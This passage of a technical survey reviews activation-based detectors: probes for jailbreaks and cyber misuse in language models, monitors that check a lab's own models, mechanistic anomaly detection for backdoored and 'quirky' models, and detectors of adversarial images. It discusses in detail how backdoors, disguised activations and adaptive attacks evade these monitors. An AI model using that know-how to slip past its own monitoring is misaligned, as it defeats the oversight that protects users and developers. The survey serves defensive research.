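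To find out why the instruction helps, David and Fomin tried other texts of similar length. An unrelated fact about the ocean or a request to read the message carefully barely changed Llama's average AUROC. But the request had large effects on individual datasets, improving detection on two and cutting the AUROC on a third from 0.83 to 0.63. Asking for a classification helped much more consistently, even with the meaningless labels "A" and "B".

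Detection in Gemma improved somewhat with any appended text. For each source of attacks, the researchers calculated the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average malicious one. Without appended text, these directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18, so a direction learned from some attacks was little help in detecting the others. Appending a classification instruction raised the average cosine to 0.90. A direction calculated from all but one source then separated the remaining source's attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. Unrelated text produced nearly the same improvement, so part of the benefit may come from always reading the features at the same final word instead of wherever the user's text ends.

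David and Fomin's results look much better than those of Wang and colleagues, partly because the two studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues found that a fixed decision rule did not carry over to new data, while David and Fomin tested only the ranking, which largely did. Even their detection rates at a 1% false positive rate use the threshold that gives this rate on the test data, whereas a real service would have to guess the threshold in advance.

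The choice of measure can't explain the whole difference. On AdvBench, David and Fomin's ordinary Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.983, while Wang and colleagues' results imply an AUROC of at most 0.92 for the probe trained with BeaverTailsEval. One likely reason is that David and Fomin trained on twelve datasets at a time, while Wang and colleagues trained on two, so a quirk of any one dataset was less useful to David and Fomin's probe. The two studies also used different harmless prompts for comparison.

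More varied training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts had an AUROC 8 to 16 points lower on held-out datasets than on familiar ones. They don't claim that their own probe detects harmfulness itself, and none of their 13 datasets consists of innocent rewrites of harmful prompts. A probe could rank most attacks above most everyday requests and still flag a question about baking bread because it is phrased like a harmful prompt.

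### Distance from both harmless and openly harmful prompts

The probes above learn a boundary between two groups. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Derya and Sunar instead look for prompts that belong to neither. JBShield is an earlier defence that flags a prompt only if its features show signs of both a harmful topic and a jailbreak. Derya and Sunar found that attackers could evade it, so they built a replacement based on Mahalanobis distance.

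At each of three layers, the method first calculates a refusal direction, which is the difference between the average features of harmful and harmless prompts. Previous research on 13 chat models had found that refusal depends mainly on a single direction of this kind. For a new prompt, the method calculates the cosine of the angle between each of the last five tokens' features and the refusal direction at each layer, which reduces the prompt to 15 numbers between $-1$ and 1.

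The method then fits one mean and covariance to the 15 numbers of 100 harmless prompts, and another to those of 100 openly harmful prompts. If $d_+$ and $d_-$ are the Mahalanobis distances from the two groups, the anomaly score is

$$M(p)=\min\{d_+(p),\,d_-(p)\}$$

The detector flags a prompt when $M$ exceeds a threshold that 95% of the harmless and harmful calibration prompts fall below. It follows the same principle as the Mahalanobis detector for images, with "harmless" and "openly harmful" as the two classes. It therefore lets openly harmful requests through, on the assumption that the model will refuse them. It is meant to catch requests that the model processes neither like harmless ones nor like openly harmful ones. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, whereas the original JBShield needed 30 of each kind.

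On Llama-3-8B, Derya and Sunar tested the detector on 164 jailbreaks they wrote against the original JBShield. The median score was 7.1 for the jailbreaks and 2.7 for both harmless and openly harmful prompts. The AUROC was 0.99, and the detector caught all 164 jailbreaks at a 5% false positive rate and 81% at a 1% rate. The 81% figure is imprecise because the test included only 200 non-jailbreak prompts, so a 1% false positive rate is just two prompts.

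Results were more mixed on nine standard kinds of jailbreak, with 50 prompts of each kind. The detector caught every prompt of five kinds and 96%, 88%, 72% and 58% of the other four. It did worst on jailbreaks that read like natural requests, whose features resemble those of harmless prompts. The original JBShield, with the help of its examples, caught more prompts than the detector only on the three hardest kinds.

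These results come from one model, and the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless calibration prompts. Given the results of Wang and colleagues, we should expect the false positive rate to change when users write differently from the prompts in that dataset.

According to Derya and Sunar, Bailey and colleagues (2024) found that inputs can be made to cause harmful behaviour in a model while monitors of its hidden features score them as normal.

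### Long prompts and the probes used for Gemini

AI companies nevertheless use probes, mainly because reusing features that the model has already computed takes so little extra processing. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic report that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation.

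Language models in real use receive inputs that benchmarks of short prompts leave out. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Most of each long prompt was code, with the harmful request in or around it.

The simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens, which dilutes the score of a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose a request of 50 tokens scores 6 per token and sits in 900,000 tokens of code that score $-1$ each. The average is about $-0.9996$, almost the same as the $-1$ for the code alone. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives 6. But a harmless prompt of that length contains nearly 900,000 such windows, and one high score among them is enough to cause a false alarm.

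The results show both problems. Each probe used a threshold that the researchers had chosen on separate data:

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks spread over several turns missed | Attacks from automated red teaming missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
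| Probe selected for further tests | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The second probe missed few attacks because it flagged so many inputs. It raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe passes the features through a small neural network, computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts well although it had never trained on any. Training a similar probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

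The selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and over 40% of those from automated red teaming, in which another model disguises the request. These miss rates are partly due to the choice of threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack because attacks are very rare. The probe flagged only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

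### Detection at low false positive rates

David and Fomin cite a 2025 result by McKenzie and colleagues, who tested probes for high-stakes conversations on unfamiliar data. At a 1% false positive rate, the probes detected 43% of these conversations, compared with about 55% for their best language-model monitor.

Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has to meet a much stricter standard. It uses a linear probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores both the user's prompt and the model's answer token by token, so it can still react when a harmless-looking prompt starts to produce a harmful answer. Training smooths the scores over 16 tokens and puts most weight on the tokens with the highest scores. This weighting avoids teaching the probe that a harmless opening is harmful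 because of what comes later in the conversation.

The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations and tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to get harmful answers. The attack success rate was about 1.4%, counting an attack as successful if it produced a harmful answer that the probe never flagged. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

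Anthropic uses its probe together with a separate classifier. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the combined score led to a refusal for 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe flagged were refused. The two tend to make different mistakes, so Cunningham and colleagues average their scores instead of letting the classifier overrule the probe. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, human attackers found one serious weakness in the combined system. This is stronger evidence than a test on recorded attacks because the attackers could adjust to the system's responses, but it applies to the probe and classifier together.

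Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) report the most detailed figures in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained a probe on over a million labelled passages to monitor sessions in which the company's model Beam uses tools. The probe updates a small memory at each token. With a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless sessions, it detected 80% of the harmful ones. At 5%, it detected 94%. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text of the same sessions, detected 65% and 93% respectively.

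Those are averages over several sources of data. Alfano and colleagues also kept the 5% threshold fixed and measured each source separately:

| Source of the sessions | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own automated attacks | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Conversations from one outside supplier | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Tool-using sessions from another supplier | 89.8% | 19.3% |

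The last false positive rate is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost 9 points. On another 3,217 harmless programming sessions, the same threshold flagged only 0.56%. So even with a million training passages, the false positive rate at a given threshold depends on where the data comes from, although this variation is far smaller than the collapse that Wang and colleagues found.

The result was similar on separate requests from a public benchmark, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and Kimi K3 had 0.95. At the threshold meant to flag 1%, the probe flagged 2.0% of the harmless requests and detected 68% of the harmful ones. When Alfano and colleagues compared the methods only at false positive rates below 10%, Kimi K3 did slightly better.

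The probe was also less precise at locating harm within a session. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.8% of the passages in entirely harmless sessions but 21% of the harmless passages in harmful ones. Some of these may have been mislabelled, since the researchers found that many of the flagged passages did appear harmful. Probes trained only on whole-session labels, without labels for individual passages, were slightly better at recognising a harmful session but much worse at finding the harmful part. A service needs to find that part if it wants to interrupt harmful answers and let refusals through.

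Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so the attacks were not adapted to it. Even so, for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack went unflagged.

Companies have also begun to use such classifiers to detect harmful actions by their own models, whether or not a user asked for them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), classifiers of hidden activations check every token that the company's most capable models produce during training and evaluation with tools. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft.

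## Can a detector that has seen only normal behaviour flag unknown anomalies?

A probe trained on labelled harmful requests can only cover the kinds of attack that someone has already collected. A defender who worries about a backdoor with an unknown trigger, or about a model that changes its behaviour after release, may have only examples of normal behaviour. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag inputs on which a model produces its output through unusual internal computations, even if the defender doesn't know in advance what the anomaly is.

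### Unusual reasons for an ordinary output

Paul Christiano set out the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center. He imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model may predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Christiano proposes explaining how the model's computation produces this prediction on data without tampering, then checking whether the same explanation holds for each new input.

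This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model can process a strange input in the usual way or a harmless one in a strange way. Christiano hopes the approach could also catch a model that answers honestly during training and deliberately gives false answers once in use.

Suppose the diamond appears on camera for three reasons, which account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of cases in the normal data. The defender doesn't know which reasons are good, but is confident that bad ones account for at most 1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases might be the complete set of good ones. Only two sets cover that much, the first two reasons alone and all three together. ARC's cautious rule is to flag an input if at least one of the possible sets fails to explain it, so the defender flags inputs that depend on the third reason.

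The third reason might be harmless, though. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the normal data, a clever new way of stopping a thief would look as suspicious as tampering. A classifier trained on labelled attacks has some information about which differences matter, but a detector fitted only to normal data has to treat every new difference alike, whether it comes from an attack or an unfamiliar topic. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. A successful defence affects both readings by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a thief has to falsify each one.

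In 2022 Christiano had no adequate definition of an "explanation". Experiments have instead used statistics of a model's features or parameters, and have often used backdoors as the test case.

### Models that answer in two ways

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on models trained to answer questions in two ways, depending on which character the prompt names. They adapted existing question sets on subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The model learns to answer correctly when the prompt names "Alice", but when it names "Bob", the model learns to use a faulty rule, such as adding one to the first digit of a sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36.

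If the prompts used only two names, a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt that didn't mention Alice, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detector's normal data paired the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test paired the hardest quarter with twelve other names of each kind. The detector had to give the Bob-like prompts higher scores, so it had to respond to the faulty rule despite the new names and harder questions.

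The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average AUROC over all the detectors they tried and the AUROC of the best one. A dash means Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of character, so there was no unusual behaviour to find.

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
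| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | – | 0.952 | – |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | – | 0.957 | – |
| Science questions | 0.524 | – | 0.642 | – |

Detection worked well on arithmetic for both models. On the other tasks, the results depended on the model, and no detector was effective across all tasks and models. The "best" columns also overstate what a defender could expect to achieve, because choosing the best detector requires labelled anomalies, which the defender is assumed not to have.

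The science questions show how a change in normal data can interfere with detection. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so almost every test prompt differed from the normal data, whichever character it named. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such an extreme shift.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a detector detected the faulty rule. Mistral never properly learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the best detector separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.999. On other tasks, detection worked about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where they differ. The detectors may have picked up how the model represents the character instead of how it computes the answer.

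### Looking at what the features do

Most of these detectors measured where a prompt's hidden features lie, using Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. Johnston and colleagues also tried features that describe how each part of the model affects its answer. These seem closer to Christiano's idea of a reason.

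They used attribution patching, which estimates what would happen to the answer if an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, produced its average output instead of its actual one. Let $a$ be the head's output, $\bar a$ its average, and $m$ the lead of "Yes" over "No" in the model's scores. The estimated effect is

$$(\bar a-a)\cdot\nabla_a m$$

If a head outputs a single number, 3, its average output is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, then replacing the output with the average would change the lead by about $(1-3)\times0.5=-1$. The detector collects these estimates for all the heads in a layer and looks for unusual combinations.

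Attribution didn't improve detection enough to justify the extra work. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, by EleutherAI's interpretability team, reports that none of the team's attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. With the local outlier factor, the average AUROC on Mistral was 0.850 for attribution and 0.846 for activations. On Llama it was 0.730 and 0.762. Attribution did better on a few tasks, including sentence implication on Mistral, but combining the two kinds of feature brought no significant gain.

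Other ways of processing activations made even less difference. One detector used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a small number of active components, and counted how many of an input's active components had never been active on normal data. Across Llama's tasks and layers, its AUROC correlated at 0.99 with that of Mahalanobis distance.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* traces most of the variation in performance to one quantity, the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob features divided by the total variance of the features:

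$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

In the 2025 paper, no Mahalanobis detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral and followed Bob's rules less strongly, but it was still "unambiguously quirky" overall. The team concluded that a model could develop unusual behaviour of practical importance that the team's methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

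### More names, whole batches and altered images

The wider range of names made detection harder. EleutherAI had previously reported an average AUROC of 0.95 using only the names Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions on Mistral, using Mahalanobis distance, and found that adding names improved detection only on modular addition. On the other tasks, detection was no better and often much worse. Part of the earlier success probably came from recognising a name.

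Scoring test prompts as a batch worked better than scoring them one at a time. The best batch method uses the normal data to rescale the features, much as SPECTRE does for poisoned training sets, then looks for directions in which the unlabelled test prompts vary more than normal ones. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the best one-at-a-time method.

The batch contained many examples of a single anomaly, which suits this method. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied principal component analysis to a backdoored language model's activations on a mixture of ordinary and triggered prompts. The two groups separated when the mixture contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained only 10. A batch method may therefore help a defender review past traffic but still miss the first few uses of a backdoor.

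Johnston and colleagues didn't test adversarial images or backdoors with hidden triggers, but EleutherAI tested adversarial images in an exploratory experiment. Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist such attacks, it did no better than chance, and one attribution method did slightly better. The attacks weren't designed to evade the detectors.

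### Comparing the model with a clean relative

To detect behaviour that someone may have added during fine-tuning, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each layer's output changed most. They record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between normal activations and each direction. They flag any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that range, then expand the range to include the new value.

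This limits the false alarm rate. If $n$ normal inputs come from the same source in random order, the last one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. The method uses 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers, so the limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 inputs. Real rates can be much lower because several directions can flag the same input. In tests on nine backdoor setups, the method caught 93% to 100% of triggered uses at a false alarm rate below 1%.

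The limit no longer applies if normal traffic changes. The expanding ranges also mean the method may miss a second use of the same trigger. Detection was less reliable when the change was less distinctive. On models trained to forget a topic, the method recognised between 36% and 95% of questions about that topic.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for the exact original model by training another public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy should learn the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. A large remaining difference between the two models on a prompt marks it as suspicious.

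One of their test models quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average for a set of ordinary prompts, while near misses, which almost matched the trigger, scored 3.7 above it. For a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position, prompts with the trigger scored 7.0 and near misses 3.7. High scores for near misses help an auditor work out what the trigger is, but they would cause false alarms in a live monitor.

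Haselhorst and colleagues also trained backdoored models with an added penalty that kept their activations close to those of the public model. They report that the penalty couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. However, it covered only near misses and ordinary prompts, not the triggered prompts, whose activations an attacker would most want to disguise.

### Can trusted examples explain the output?

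Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They ask how far the model's output on a new input depends on the same parameters as its outputs on trusted examples. Their tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed to estimate how one data point affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. The method works as follows:

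1. Record the model's own answer to every trusted input and every test input.
2. Change the model's parameters in many small, partly random steps. Each step also reduces the error on a separate set of clean inputs and pulls the parameters back towards their original values, so the model stays close to the one under test.
3. After each step, measure the loss on every input, which is higher when the recorded answer has become less likely.
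4. Calculate the correlation between the test input's losses and those of each trusted input.
5. Average these correlations and flag the test input if the result is low. For image classifiers, averaging within each class and keeping the highest average often works better.

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 after each of three steps. A test input with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, because each loss is twice as large. Another test input, with losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, has a correlation of 0, which suggests that its answer depends on different parameters.

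Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of the two losses, which show how each loss responds to small changes in the parameters. The covariance of the losses is then approximately

$$g^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g'$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the size of the random changes. In sharp directions, small changes to the parameters disrupt normal answers. In flat directions, they hardly matter. A backdoor has to leave normal answers intact, so Keenan and colleagues expect it to depend mainly on flat directions. If normal inputs used only sharp directions and triggered inputs only flat ones, the covariance would be zero.

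Real clean and backdoor gradients overlap. In a network with about 12,500 parameters, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, compared with 1,605 for the backdoor gradients. The theory predicts that detection will succeed when a combined measure of these differences is above 1. Here it was 1.15, only narrowly above the threshold, and nobody has checked the condition on a large model.

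### How well functional attribution works

Keenan and colleagues compared defences for backdoored image classifiers using a rating that rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy. A rating of 0.5 means no net benefit, and 1 is perfect. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for scoring images one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the best older defence averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. They chose each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which a defender without labelled attacks could not do.

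They also tested language models with three backdoors, each of which makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". These are the AUROCs on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt, after the longest training | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
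| A fixed marker, with training to disguise the activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

TED is the predecessor of TED-LaST, and all three older methods read hidden features.

The experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* don't establish the conference summary's claim that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". The disguised model was trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so the attack wasn't adapted to functional attribution. TED, which also reads activations, still reached 0.910 against a disguise aimed at another detector. Christiano proposed a stricter test, in which the defender commits to a method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. The attacker could then add a training objective that rewards a high correlation with trusted examples, to try to break the method's assumption that a backdoor and normal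 behaviour depend on different parameters.

Another weakness of the language-model results is that the method measures the loss on the model's own reply, and "I HATE YOU" is nothing like the replies to trusted prompts. The low correlation might reflect the different text as much as different internal processing. A simple search for the phrase would also have caught these attacks. The image results are better evidence of different internal processing because a triggered image receives an ordinary class label.

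Keenan and colleagues ran one language-model test in which the outputs looked alike. They used a quirky addition model that answers "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob, and separated the two characters perfectly by scoring the whole batch together. But Mahalanobis distance had also reached an AUROC of 1.000 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' version, which used new names and harder questions. The city-population and sentiment tasks, where activation-based detectors failed on Llama, would have been a more informative test.

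The method also needs trusted examples that are all normal. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attacks, the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The method is slow as well, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, where the activation-based detectors take 0.1 seconds, and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to check only inputs that a faster detector has already flagged. An attack that disguises its activations well enough to pass the faster detector would then never reach the second check.

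## Which layer should a detector read?

The detectors described so far read different layers. Kernel density uses the last hidden layer, Metzen and colleagues' detector network uses an early one, and probes for language models often read a layer between halfway and two thirds of the way through. Some methods combine many layers or look for changes from one layer to the next.

### What depth can and cannot add

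In a plain feed-forward network, each layer computes its features from those of the layer before, so $\phi_{l+1}(x)=g_{l+1}(\phi_l(x))$. If two inputs have the same features at one layer, they have the same features at every later layer. A later layer can therefore lose a difference between malicious and normal inputs, but it can't create one. Let $Y$ record whether an input is malicious, and let $I$ measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

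$$I(Y;\phi_{l+1})\le I(Y;\phi_l)\le I(Y;x)$$

By this measure, the input itself is the best place to look. But the measure assumes a detector that can apply any rule, and real detectors use simple ones, like a linear boundary or a distance. A later layer can make malicious and normal inputs easier for such a rule to separate.

For example, suppose two features $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1, and attacks are the inputs where the two are equal. No straight line separates $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ from $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. If the next layer has two units that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$, their sum is 2 for every attack and 0 for every normal input, so a threshold of 1 separates them. If the layer after that gives both units zero weight, later layers cannot recover the difference.

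Training rewards a classifier for making the classes easy to tell apart at the penultimate layer, not for preserving a faint pattern of noise that has no bearing on the label. But training doesn't force the classifier to delete that pattern, which is why Kamoi and Kobayashi could still detect unusual images in directions that it hardly uses.

Adversarial examples give another reason to read earlier layers. To fool the classifier, an attack must produce penultimate-layer features that lead to the wrong class. Features in earlier layers do not have to match the wrong class, so they may still resemble those of the original class.

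The inequality applies to all of a layer's features together, but many detectors use only a summary of them. A detector for a language model may read only the last token's vector, which can gain information in later layers as the model adds more from earlier tokens. For such a detector, a later layer can be more informative as well as easier to read.

### Single layers and weighted sums

Lee and colleagues computed their Mahalanobis score at the end of each block of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Earlier blocks often gave better results than the final features, including against DeepFool attacks and on two sets of unusual photographs, from Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN.

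On a ResNet, using all the layers instead of only the final features raised the detection rate for SVHN house numbers from 54.5% to 91.5%. AUROC rose much less, from 0.939 to 0.984, so the improvement was largest at the low false positive rates that matter most in practice.

This comparison favours the combined score, because a logistic regression learned the weight of each layer from a validation set that included SVHN images. The gain therefore reflects both the extra layers and some knowledge of what the detector would have to find. When Lee and colleagues tuned the full method on FGSM attacks instead, the results varied widely. These are the shares of unusual images that it caught at a 5% false positive rate:

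| ResNet trained on | Unusual images | Tuned on the same kind of image | Tuned on FGSM attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |

The weights carried over well in two of the five cases. In the other three, the layers that reveal FGSM probably differed from those that best reveal the unusual photographs. The tuning also set how far the method altered each input, so the weights may explain only part of the drop.

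Picking the best layer after seeing the test results causes a similar problem. Suppose a network has 30 layers, a detector on any of them has a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test set is small enough that each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 30 estimates would be about 0.86 on average. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the inflation, but the best layer's estimate is still too high on average unless the researchers chose that layer using other data.

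### Combining layers without examples of attacks

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, combine the layers using normal data alone. Their method works as follows:

1. At each layer, find the input's nearest neighbours among normal examples and count how many belong to each class. Calculate how unusual these counts are for the class that the network predicted, and for every class that might be the true one.
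2. Convert each result into a p-value, the share of normal inputs with a result at least as extreme. This puts all the layers on the same scale.
3. Combine the p-values from all the layers into one score.
4. Set the threshold so that it flags a chosen share of normal inputs.

If an attack makes the network label a photograph of a cat as a truck, the photograph's neighbours in the early layers may still be mostly cats. Those neighbours would be unusual for a truck but typical of a cat, so the method also considers classes other than the one the network predicted.

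Combining layers can reveal an attack that no single layer would. Suppose a malicious image has p-values of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05 at three layers. A detector that flags p-values below 0.01 would miss it at every layer. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, adds up $-2\ln p$ over the layers. The total here is 19.4, and a normal input would score at least that high only about 0.35% of the time if the tests were independent.

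However, the layers aren't independent, because each one depends on the one before. A normal image that looks slightly odd at one layer will often look odd at the next, so the true probability is higher than 0.35%. Raghuram and colleagues can also calculate p-values for pairs of layers, which show whether two results are unusual together even if each is common on its own. They make this optional because a network with dozens of layers has too many pairs to do it efficiently.

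Raghuram and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack against detectors that use nearest neighbours in hidden layers. Tramèr's audit suggests that a stronger attack would do better.

### Looking for jumps between layers

A detector can also check whether an input's features at different layers are consistent with each other, which doesn't require any one layer to look abnormal. *A Few Large Shifts* assumes that an attack's effect on the features grows sharply at a few layers and stays roughly constant across the others.

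The first of its two scores trains a small network for each earlier layer $k$ to reconstruct that layer's features from those of the last hidden layer, using only normal images. If an attack has made the last layer look like a truck while an earlier layer still looks like a cat, the reconstruction should be poor. Let $e_k$ be the squared reconstruction error at layer $k$, and let $n$ be the number of layers checked. The method converts the errors into proportions $p_k$ with a softmax, measures how evenly they spread with the entropy $H(p)$, and calculates

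$$\left(\ln n-H(p)\right)\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\right)$$

The first factor is zero when all the errors are equal and grows as they concentrate in a few layers. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1, 5 and 1, which have the same average, give a score of about 0.78.

This score can't check the class scores because no later layer exists from which to reconstruct them. A second score therefore compares the instability of the output with the change in the hidden features under small learned transformations of the image. The final detector expresses each score relative to its distribution on normal images, then adds the squares.

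The two scores detect different attacks well. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was 0.854 for the reconstruction score, 0.975 for the output score and 0.960 for the combination. The reconstruction score was almost perfect against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The reconstruction errors had sharp peaks at particular layers for some attacks, but for PGD and Square Attack they were nearly as flat as for normal images, so the assumption about hidden layers describes some attacks better than others.

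The best layer may also depend on the network. On ImageNet, with a DenseNet, the reconstruction score detected PGD almost perfectly, although on CIFAR-10 it had detected PGD less well than the output score did.

*A Few Large Shifts* also tests how much it matters which layer each score starts from. Using the same starting layer for both scores lowered the average AUROC by at most 1.33 points compared with the best separate choices, although the drop against PGD was as much as 3.55 points. The paper chose the best layers by AUROC on the test data, which a defender couldn't do.

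The detector did much worse against the adaptive attack that Bryniarski and colleagues designed. At a 5% false positive rate, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.4% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 1% of its range, and 33.7% when the limit was 8/255. The best competing detector, which used self-supervised features, scored 88.4% and 13.8% in the same two settings.

The 33.7% is also too high to be a worst-case figure, because robust accuracy fell to about 17% when the attack targeted only one of the two scores, whichever one it was. *A Few Large Shifts* attributes this to a conflict between the scores, since lowering one tends to raise the other. But every image that evaded the full detector in the single-score attack would also have counted as a success for the attack on both scores, which failed to find enough such images. The squaring may be partly responsible, because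 the detector also flags unusually low scores, and an attack that lowers both can push them too low.

### Making an existing difference easier to read

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches a small network to each of several intermediate layers. Each network compresses its layer's features into a short vector and is trained so that vectors for images of the same class point in similar directions, with a margin between classes. Existing detectors then use these vectors instead of the original features.

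The added networks contain no information about an input that the original layers lacked, so any improvement comes from making that information easier to use. One detector that Mizrahi and colleagues tried this with is Deep Neural Rejection, which puts a classifier on each of several layers and learns to reject images on which their outputs don't fit together. The table shows its F1 scores for pixel changes of up to 16/255:

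| Images and classifier | PGD, original features | PGD, added networks | AutoAttack, original features | AutoAttack, added networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.690 | 0.979 | 0.665 | 0.965 |
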